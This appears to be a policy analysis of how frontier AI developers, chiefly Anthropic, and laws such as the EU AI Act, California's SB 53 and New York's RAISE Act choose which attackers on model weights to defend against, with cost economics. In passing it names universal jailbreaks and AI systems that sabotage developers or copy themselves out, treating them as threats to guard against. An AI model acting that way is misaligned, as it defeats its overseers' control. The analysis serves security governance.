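Anthropic justified the exclusions on the grounds that it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to cause harm, presumably because a state with a weapons programme already employs experts more capable than the model. This argument is reasonable and doesn't depend on what the defences would cost, but it assumes that only the thief will use the model. A state could pass its copy to an ally or a terrorist group, or lose it to another thief, and whoever received it might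 gain a great deal.

### What changed about insiders in May 2025

In March 2025, a footnote to the list excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic promised controls to deal with most other insider risk. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Later that month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for its new model Claude Opus 4.

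A "sophisticated" insider here is anyone who has permanent access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, even if they know nothing about hacking. A basic insider has no access to these systems. The revised promise therefore left out the employees best placed to take the weights. The main list still included "internal employees", so anyone who skipped the footnote would have thought the promise covered them all.

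The March version had already put state programmes that target Anthropic through "insider compromise" out of scope, so the new wording on state-compromised insiders changed less than it seems to. The larger change was to exclude a trusted employee who acts alone, perhaps for money or because of a grievance. RAND's OC3 class includes insiders with significant access, so a company could meet ASL-3 without reaching RAND's SL3, despite the shared number.

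Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" in its version history. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. For weapons, the company worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak (wording that reliably defeats the safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so those employees added little to the overall risk. For models that could do a junior researcher's job, it mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

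The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. One employee who posts the weights online gives everyone a copy. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic expected to strengthen its defences against a new jailbreak within days or weeks. It has no similar remedy for stolen weights. The small number of trusted employees makes such a theft less likely but does not limit the harm.

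Anthropic did build defences that would hinder these employees. Anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company also limits outgoing data. These measures were among more than 100 new controls. Security and related jobs made up 5.2 per cent of the company's staff, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent anticipated in the standard.

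The excluded insider therefore faces obstacles, but Anthropic does not promise that they are enough to prevent theft. If a trusted engineer could still take the weights, that would not give an auditor a reason to fail the company under ASL-3. The footnote also doesn't specify whose employees it means. Administrators at an outside company that hosts the models might have similar access, although Anthropic requires its hosting partners to have insider protections.

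Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard just before it had to meet it, and the timing invites suspicion. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so its own policy required it to apply the standard. It may have found that it could not stop a trusted insider in time, or it may have thought harder about which thefts mattered. Its published reasons are about risk, and no public evidence shows that the real reason was cost or a missed deadline.

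### How version 3 divided the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 separated the commitments Anthropic would keep regardless of what its rivals did from its recommendations for all frontier developers. Anthropic kept the existing ASL-3 protections as a commitment but made protection against theft by states a recommendation to the industry. It also no longer implied that it would pause development if it could not keep the risk acceptably low.

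Those earlier promises had always allowed exceptions. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer seemed about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made this much easier by letting Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy started from a high level of protection that the company could reduce if rivals did less, while the new one starts from a lower level that Anthropic will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

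Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps this division. It sets out four capabilities that call for stronger protection.

| What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | Attackers in its recommendations to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Individuals and fairly small teams, including opportunistic thieves |
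| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups; security roughly at SL4 |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | The AI system itself |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research new defences against the best-resourced attackers; log all critical development work and use AI to look for threats | Users and thieves backed by top-tier states; insiders with the highest access; the AI system itself |

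The right-hand column goes much further than the old policy. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends controls on malicious insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". It also treats AI systems themselves as possible attackers, and RAND's classes don't include them.

The middle column lists few attackers. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain ASL-3 but does not repeat the list of groups that the standard covers, so readers have to look for it in older documents. Anthropic mentions the best-resourced attackers only as the subject of research projects and does not commit to stopping them by any date.

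The recommendation for the most capable models also has a gap. It calls for developers to argue that theft will not help anyone cause a catastrophe, even someone backed by a top-tier state, and suggests that this would mean security roughly at SL4. But SL4 is not meant to stop leading states' top-priority operations, and a model that could automate AI research might attract one. The May 2025 version had included the caveat that such a model might need more than ASL-4.

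Anthropic recommends that developers prepare for the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Developers or countries inside such a regime would not have to plan for theft by one another. This unusual exemption could save a lot of money and would reward those who join. It would also make security depend on judging intentions, which the IAEA treats with caution when a group is highly capable. A country can leave a regime within months, and by then it may be too late for the others to build SL4 defences.

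Anthropic has also made promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match them, delaying development if it has to. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but will not necessarily delay development. Anthropic admits that it often will not have enough information to know which of these situations it is in.

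### Why Anthropic will not promise more alone

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the public depends on every frontier developer. If one paused development to build better protections while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on leading models, and the world might become less safe.

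This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but it applies less well to security. A developer that stops training loses ground to its rivals, while one that guards its weights keeps rivals from using its work. If a reckless competitor or a hostile state stole the leading model, it would create the situation Anthropic wants to avoid. Good security does slow research, though, because people work more slowly on isolated networks and with strict limits on access.

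One version of the argument does apply to theft. Suppose three companies have models of about equal ability, and a terrorist group would be satisfied with any of them. If only one company reaches SL4, the group can try the other two, and the public gains little from the first company's effort. Nuclear plants are different because guarding one well protects the people nearby even if other plants are poorly guarded. The argument is weaker when one company is well ahead, because a thief who wants its model can't get an equivalent from anyone else.

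Some defences may also be beyond any company for now. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, has argued that SL5 isn't currently possible. Thiergart and colleagues suggested that companies may need the government's help to vet staff. But this argument is about SL5, and the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations was SL4.

Anthropic proposes regulation to solve the problem of acting alone. It thinks third parties should decide which developers have to show that their models are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted the industry to slow down, and proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on the speed of development. But he called stopping or pausing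 AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has also accepted some delay without waiting for a law. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had postponed a release because its filters against misuse were not good enough. It had also restricted its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei called such delays costly but was prepared to extend this one in January. This weakens any claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to be cautious alone. But six weeks is short compared with the years it would take to produce buildings and chips that can withstand state attackers, and the reported reasons for the measures were misuse and unauthorised actions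 by the model, not theft of its weights.

### Is a promise that the company can rewrite a requirement?

Critics replied that a promise that disappears when it becomes inconvenient does not bind the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the new policy left almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. He wrote that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for its decisions, but "They decide what is a good argument."

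Karnofsky expected the complaint and pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not have similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic did not correct that impression, and that some people now trust its promises less.

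Anthropic dropped its plan for state-proof security before the plan had become binding. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote its policy, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do a junior researcher's whole job, though it found this increasingly hard to rule out. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals, along with ASL-3 security, which was already in place. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and the others do not, "has not yet arisen". It seems to have withdrawn the promise because it expected the promise to be too hard to keep.

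Williams and Freund came to prefer this because it is more honest than keeping the promise and breaking it later. It still supports the critics' main point, because a requirement matters most when the company would rather not comply, and this one did not last until then.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause. Under version 3, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must acknowledge significant risks even if it decides to go ahead. This separates assessing the danger from deciding what to do about it, much as GAO wanted the NRC to separate its threat assessment from the industry's objections. The separation is incomplete because Anthropic both writes the assessment and makes the decision.

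### Who can change the attacker

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Nobody outside the company has to agree. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. By comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its design basis threat for power plants twice in more than 25 years.

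Frequent revision is not necessarily bad in such a fast-moving field, and Anthropic is more open about its revisions than the NRC is. It publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes, so anyone can compare the two footnotes on insiders. The public still does not know which weapons the NRC commissioners removed in 2003.

Outside checks are weaker. The policy requires an external review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has also removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release or make Anthropic defend against an attacker it has excluded. A separate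 yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but does not assess how good the results were.

In November, Anthropic also gave outside organisations, including the AI evaluator METR, "employee-like access" to its models, as Johnson reported. These organisations may notice problems that a reader of the public reports would miss, but their access does not give them a say in which attackers Anthropic must defend its model weights against.

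### How far this resembles the nuclear objections

Some of Anthropic's reasons resemble those the nuclear industry gave in 2003. Anthropic's point that few employees could steal weights is about likelihood, like the industry's point about large vehicle bombs. Anthropic's claim that SL5 isn't possible yet is similar to the industry's complaint that some plants lacked the land to keep a larger bomb away.

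The NRC, however, kept the active insider among the attackers to defend against, despite the industry's objections. Anthropic had no regulator to persuade, and it removed the trusted insider from the attackers it says it defends against. In this respect it is more like the Department of Energy, which also decided for itself which attackers to defend against.

The argument about competitors had no real equivalent in the nuclear debate. American nuclear plants all had to meet the NRC's rule, so a company that hired more guards did not have to worry that its rivals would ignore the same threat. A common rule for AI developers would remove much of that worry about domestic rivals, but less of it about foreign ones.

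The evidence that cost drove Anthropic's changes is incomplete. Williams and Freund wrote that the company had concluded it would be "prohibitively costly" to meet some of its commitments alone. That is evidence that cost was part of the reason for version 3, but not that it led to the change on insiders nine months earlier. The nuclear industry told the NRC what it thought each defence would cost per site, whereas neither Anthropic's policy nor its public plan for future work estimates the cost of SL4 or of stopping a trusted insider.

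Anthropic has also tried to measure how much productivity its researchers would lose under extremely secure conditions. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) sets public security goals that the company does not treat as firm commitments. In May the company postponed a trial of such conditions to concentrate on more general improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments to test the productivity loss, but it had not focused on matching physical security, "in favor of other work". It planned to start running finished models in isolated environments soon. The public roadmap does not include the productivity results, which would help outsiders judge whether SL4 is too great a burden for one company or merely unwelcome.

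## Which attackers do present laws require AI companies to defend against?

Anthropic can change which attackers its policy covers without asking anyone outside the company. The two main laws on frontier model safety, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, give such policies some legal force but leave the choice of attacker mostly to the companies. Neither law specifies an attacker that a developer must be able to stop. Drafts of the EU's detailed guidance specified one, using RAND's levels, but the final version does not.

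Most other places lack even this much regulation. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law.

### Three ways to write the rule

Lawmakers can deal with the attacker in three ways:

- **Name the attacker.** The NRC does this for nuclear plants, and can test them against that attacker.
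- **Tell the company to name one.** Officials can check that the company has done so and that its defences match, but the company decides how strong the attacker is.
- **Ask only for "adequate" or "reasonable" security.** Officials then have to show that a company fell short of a standard that nobody wrote down in advance.

Suppose ten criminals spend four months and half a million dollars trying to steal a model's weights, and succeed. If the law had required the company to defend against a group of that size, officials would have a strong case against it. If the company had chosen which attackers to defend against and promised to stop only lone hackers, it would have kept its promise, and officials would have to argue that the promise was too weak. If the law had required adequate security, officials and the company would argue after the theft about whether the company should have prepared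 for such a group.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires for security | Who picks the attacker | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | An "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Nobody in advance | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that choose to sign | A "Security Goal" listing the attackers, and defences to match | The company, within loose limits | None of its own; the Act's fines still apply |
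| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A published account of how the company secures unreleased weights | The company, if it names one at all | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | The company, if it names one at all | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
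| UK cyber security code | Organisations that choose to follow it | An evaluation of the threats to their own AI systems | The organisation | None |

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies that provide these models must adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on. The Act's introductory recitals mention leaks and theft but do not describe the attackers.

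"Adequate" could mean anything from good passwords to an SL5 data centre. A Code of Practice gives the details, and companies can use it to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

Companies don't have to sign the Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show in some other way that they comply with the EU AI Act. Meta declined to sign, but it must still protect its models adequately. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

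### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to draft the Code. It chose them partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, led the working group on technical safeguards.

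The AI Office received 427 submissions before drafting began. The first draft drew 354 responses and the second 336. Academics, companies and civil society groups took part, and model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

This process was more open than the NRC's in 2003. Anyone could read the drafts, so groups without security clearance could object to the actual wording instead of guessing at it. But the people who described the attacker also heard the companies' objections, a weakness that GAO had found at the NRC.

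### How the attacker changed between drafts

The European Commission published the first draft in November 2024, and its drafters described it as "light in detail". Respondents asked for more concrete safeguards, and the next draft set a level of security. The table shows the wording from that draft onward.

| Version | Attackers that signatories must stop | RAND level | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
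| Second draft | Highly motivated, well-resourced non-state actors, including insiders | SL3 | Companies "encouraged" to work towards SL4 or above if they expect thieves at state level |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Well-resourced, motivated non-state adversaries, including human and AI insiders | At least SL3 or equivalent | Companies must adopt at least SL4 if they reasonably foresee attackers of class OC4 |
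| Final Code, July 2025 | Those the company specifies, which must include non-state outsiders and insiders | None | Only if the company expects them |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also committed companies to particular measures, such as keeping a register of every device that stored the weights and checking the backgrounds of people who might gain access to the weights. The drafters said they expected feedback on the level of security they had chosen.

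Some respondents then complained that the measures were too prescriptive. In the third draft, the European Commission still required companies to achieve SL3 but turned the individual measures into examples. A company could choose its own measures as long as they would stop the same attacker. Nuclear plants have the same kind of freedom under a design basis threat.

At this stage, the drafters also counted AI models as insiders, in case a model tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage its work. They let companies focus on the versions of a model that posed the most risk, such as those from late in its training.

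The third draft was also stricter about states. It required companies that expected a state to attack them to aim for SL4, which the second draft had only encouraged. RAND considers OC4 operations routine for the leading states, so a leading developer could hardly have claimed not to foresee one. Read literally, the draft would have made SL4 compulsory for the most advanced companies, none of which is known to have reached it.

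### Why the final Code has no level

The final Code reversed the third draft's approach by going back to requiring specific measures without specifying the attacker. It still cites RAND's report, but only as an example of "relevant guidance" that a company might compare itself with when it reports to the AI Office.

Both drafts ended their commitments with short notes on what had changed and why. The final Code has no such notes, so the drafters' reason for dropping SL3 is not on record. The clause on SL4 may have worried companies that could not meet it. The drafters may also have hesitated to base a European rule on a report by RAND, an American research organisation that had not offered it as a compliance regime. They had also promised to avoid burdens out of proportion to the result.

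It is hard to tell who pushed for what, because the notes refer to "feedback" without separating companies from civil society. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws, is one company that described its own requests. In *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, it reports that it asked for such programmes, along with mock attacks and better ways for outsiders to report flaws. It was pleased to find many of its recommendations in the final text. These requests would bring HackerOne business. They concern how a company tests its defences and would make sense whichever attacker it had to stop.

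The research organisation METR has published example frameworks for companies that want to follow the Code, and these show the effect of the change. The earlier example included security that met at least RAND's SL3. The version that METR (2025) issued that August, after the final Code, requires the company to protect its models against "threat actors". A developer copying the second example would still have to decide who those actors are.

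### What a company must put in its Security Goal

Under the final Code, each signatory defines a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The company must also take account of its models' current and expected capabilities.

This sets a minimum for the kinds of attacker a developer must defend against, but does little to specify how strong they must be. An amateur and a crime syndicate are both non-state external threats. The drafts required defence against "well-resourced" adversaries, so defending against amateurs alone would not have been enough, but that word has since been removed. The insider category is just as loose. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard could arguably meet the requirement even though it covers only some insiders and leaves out the employees with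 access to the weights.

A company needs to include foreign governments in its security goal only if it expects one to attack. The AI Office could reasonably question a leading developer that says it doesn't expect this. But a company that does expect an attack could still choose to defend against only a weak form of it, such as the untargeted state hacking that Anthropic covers.

The Code limits this freedom in two ways. Firstly, signatories have to put a list of measures in place whatever their goal. The European Commission included the following for unreleased weights:

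- a secure register of all devices and locations that hold a copy;
- controls on access, with an alert if somebody copies the weights to a device the company does not manage;
- strong encryption in storage and in transit, with the keys on a dedicated security chip;
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep the data;
- where appropriate, hardware that shields the weights while the model runs;
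- physical access to data centres only for people who need it.

A company may replace a listed measure if the alternative achieves the same purpose. It can also phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable.

Secondly, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks, including the risk from theft, to be acceptable with a margin for error. Suppose a company reports that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon and that its defences would stop only amateurs. The AI Office could reply that the remaining risk is too high, even though the goal names every required kind of attacker. This is probably officials' best argument against a weak goal. However, the company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so officials would have to challenge those too.

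The Code exempts a model from all its security commitments if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense, since few thieves would go to much trouble to steal a model worse than one they could get for free. A developer's duty to protect an ageing model can therefore end when somebody else publishes a better one. The test could be awkward to apply, because a model might be weaker than a public one at most tasks but better at designing viruses, and the exemption does not specify how to compare them.

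### What European officials can enforce

A signatory has to report its Security Goal, its defences and how they meet the goal to the AI Office, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months. Officials see the full report unless a national security law that binds the company requires redactions. An American developer might therefore have to redact the details about foreign spies that would matter most.

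These reports should let the AI Office compare which attackers different companies have chosen to defend against. If four developers plan for organised crime and a fifth only for lone hackers, officials have good reason to ask the fifth why. The comparison is less useful if all five choose the same weak attacker.

Officials could most easily enforce the rules against a company that had not written a security goal, or had skipped a listed measure without replacing it. It would be harder to prove that a company's defences fail to meet its own goal, because someone would have to test them, and harder still to prove that the goal itself is too weak. Against a company that never signed the Code, officials could rely only on the Act's requirement of "adequate" protection, although they could cite the Code as evidence of what other developers achieve.

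The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, as the Future of Life Institute explains, it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. It can also impose fines of up to €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone over the security of model weights, so nobody yet knows how it will interpret "adequate".

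### California enforces the company's own words

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025) and took effect at the start of 2026. MultiState (2025) describes it as largely a transparency law. Developers whose models exceed a computing threshold must publish a basic report on each model. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk.

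Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists what the framework must contain, including a description of how the developer protects unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers every possible thief but doesn't specify how strong a thief the developer should plan for. A developer could describe its encryption and access controls at length without specifying which attackers they would stop.

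The law does require a large developer to follow the framework it has published. A company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear (Stelling, Murray and colleagues 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and trivial for the largest developers, which would probably suffer more from bad publicity.

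A rule like this works only as well as the promises it enforces. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also found that vague commitments often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

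Vague security commitments make SB 53 hard for California's attorney general to enforce. The state has a specific violation to prove if a developer promises to stop organised crime groups and its defences plainly can't, but it has much less to work with if the developer promises only "appropriate" protection. Companies that make specific promises therefore take on more legal risk, which gives their lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer wording next time.

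A developer can also change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. In May 2025, Anthropic dropped trusted insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 standard covers, and published the change and its reasons. The change would apparently have been lawful under SB 53, which was not yet in force.

### When California wants to hear about a theft

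*California SB 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The definition includes unauthorised access to model weights and their removal from the company, but only if this results in death or bodily injury.

The developer may therefore have nothing to report under this heading if an intelligence service copies a model and uses it quietly for years, or if a thief posts the weights online and nobody has yet been hurt. By the time somebody is hurt, officials will have missed the period when a warning would have been most useful.

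SB 53's reporting limit spares companies from reporting every suspicious login, but a law could do that and still require them to report any confirmed theft. The limit also makes it harder to decide which attackers companies must defend against. Threat analysts need to know who has tried to steal weights and how far they got, and SB 53 will give them little of that information.

### New York considered a stricter standard

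The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, praised it in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) for requiring "reasonable" safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and safeguards, and for directing companies to avoid releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The group argued that these requirements would provide recourse against a company that failed to protect the public.

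This wording would have stopped a company from escaping responsibility by promising very little. If a developer had defended only against amateurs, the state could have argued that no reasonable developer would do so. But the company might not have learned what "reasonable" meant until a court decided, perhaps after a theft. Judges would then have had to decide which attackers the company should have defended against, with less access to intelligence than the NRC's commissioners had.

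Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended law has higher fines for repeat violations than SB 53 and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it still lets them decide which attackers their security should stop.

### National rules in Britain and the United States

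The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* applies to a wide range of organisations, including ordinary software vendors that offer AI services. One of its principles tells them to evaluate the threats to their own systems and manage the risks. This is sensible for a firm with a customer service chatbot, whose likely attackers differ from those of a frontier laboratory. But it also lets the laboratory decide which attackers to defend against, with no penalty for a poor choice.

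In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued new export controls on advanced chips that also covered the weights of the most capable unpublished models and set security conditions for them. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Export controls would have protected weights only partly anyway, because they mainly govern what leaves the country, and a developer's servers in the United States are an obvious target.

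The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told federal agencies to work with developers on protecting their technology from hackers and insiders. It also called for military and intelligence data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. The plan does not require companies to protect their commercial models against those states, even if theft of the weights would be equally dangerous.

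Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a federal law to go beyond SB 53 by giving agencies the power to set formal standards and enforce them. An agency could then specify which attacker companies must defend against, and change it later without waiting for Congress. The group suggested that the standards could draw on the best practices in the industry's own commitments. That would help with companies that lag behind their rivals, but it would do less about attackers that no company's commitments cover. Even Anthropic, which scored highest in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, does not promise to stop a state that specifically targets it.

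## How does the cost of defence affect which attacker is chosen?

Current laws let AI companies decide which attackers to defend against, and stronger attackers cost more to stop. Since much of the harm from a theft could fall on other people, a company that counts only its own losses will prepare for a weaker attacker than the public would want. The size of this gap depends on how much harm others would suffer and how much the defences cost, and nobody has good figures for either.

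### Why a company stops too early

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer could buy a security measure for $1 billion a year that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 5. A theft would cost the company $5 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $50 billion.

The measure saves the company an average of $0.25 billion a year (5 per cent of $5 billion), which is $0.75 billion less than it costs, so managers who answer only to shareholders would turn it down. It saves everyone together, including the company, an average of $2.75 billion a year (5 per cent of $55 billion), which is $1.75 billion more than it costs.

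The answer changes if the outside harm is small:

| Harm to others from a theft | Yearly saving for the company | Yearly saving for everyone | Worth $1 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $2.75 billion | Yes for everyone, no for the company |
| $15 billion | $0.25 billion | $1 billion | Everyone together breaks even |
| $5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion | No for either |

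Someone who thinks a stolen model would do others $5 billion of harm should therefore oppose the measure, and someone who thinks it would do $50 billion should support it, even if they agree about everything else. Evidence won't settle this disagreement soon. There is little precedent for a private AI company's security failure doing serious harm to society, as Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of security rules in other industries. The $50 billion might also be an average of very different outcomes. If 99 thefts in 100 did no harm to others and the other did $5 trillion of harm, the average would be $50 billion, but years of harmless thefts could persuade people that it was much lower.

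Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland developed a general version of this calculation in 2002. Let *v* be the chance of a breach with no extra spending, *L* the loss from a breach, and *S(z)* the chance of a breach after the company spends an extra *z*. The company gains *(v − S(z))L − z*, and it should keep spending until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. For two broad classes of *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds *vL/e*, or about 37 per cent of the expected loss with no extra spending.

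In a later version, which Gordon, Loeb and Zhou explain in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), *L* includes everyone else's loss as well as the company's. In the invented example, the company's own expected loss is 10 per cent of $5 billion, so it should never spend more than about $184 million a year if it counts only that loss. Including the harm to others raises the limit to about $2 billion. The $1 billion measure is far above the first limit and well below the second. These are upper limits, and the best amount could be much lower.

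The 37 per cent rule also fails for some kinds of defence. It works when each extra dollar buys less security than the one before, but the security of model weights may instead improve in large steps. RAND warns that heavy spending against one kind of attack, such as hacking, does not make up for a gap elsewhere, such as bribery. A company that has closed four routes out of five may be little safer from a capable thief until it pays to close the fifth. The right choice might then be to spend either very little or a great deal, and a company that considers only its own losses is likely to spend very little.

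Economists have found the same problem in ordinary cyber security. The Council of Economic Advisers wrote in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that companies may rationally underinvest in security because some of the harm falls on others. In the model in the Bank of Canada's *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), firms also underinvest because clients can't see how much security they are paying for. A regulator can remedy this in the model by setting a minimum level of security, and a law that makes firms bear more of their clients' losses works equally well.

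The second remedy would be weaker for model weights, because a company can't pay for harm that exceeds its assets, and victims may never learn that the weapon used against them came from a stolen model. A minimum standard therefore matters more, and for weights that means specifying an attacker the developer must defend against.

Companies have their own reasons to protect weights, which may be enough to make them defend against weaker attackers. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team and now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, thought these reasons might get companies to SL3 and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5 (Ladish's talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, February 2024). If he is right, most of what companies would have to do under a requirement to stop criminal gangs already pays, but meeting a requirement to stop states does not.

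### What stronger security would cost

The nuclear industry told its regulator how much individual defences would cost per site. Nobody has published cost estimates that detailed for defending model weights. The main public estimates are all for SL5, the security level meant to stop the top operations of the most capable states.

| Who | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ladish, 2024 | About a third of an AI company's whole budget | A guess, which he said was not well calibrated |
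| RAND, 2024 | Not possible yet; some measures may take years | Interviews with experts; no price |
| Nevo | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centres | His own proposal, which shows no calculation |
| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | Reachable by 2028 or 2029 if work starts now | Workshops with security staff from AI companies, data centres and government; no total price |

Ladish also said that RAND's work suggested up to five years of research and development, but that he didn't know enough to judge whether this was right.

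Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars is the easiest to misread, because Nevo does not separate the extra cost of security from the cost of the buildings and chips. Only the extra cost matters for choosing an attacker. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts construction and computing equipment for a single ordinary site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, at $32 billion, so one or two large data centres cost roughly tens of billions anyway.

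Security requirements can also add costs by delaying construction. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that starting a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 per cent of its value. If the loss scales with size, a site ten times as large would lose more than $5 billion. The estimate comes from a study of where to build data centres, so it does not show how long security work would delay one. But if a security requirement added a year to construction, the delay could cost more than the guards and shielding.

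This is a good reason to choose the attacker early. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by IAPS, a think tank that consulted 21 security experts, argues that building protection in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features can't be added later at all. For chips, Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to approach chip makers while a chip's basic design is still open, because security features take years to develop. If a regulator waits until a state attack seems likely before requiring defence against one, companies will be able to say truthfully that they cannot comply in time.

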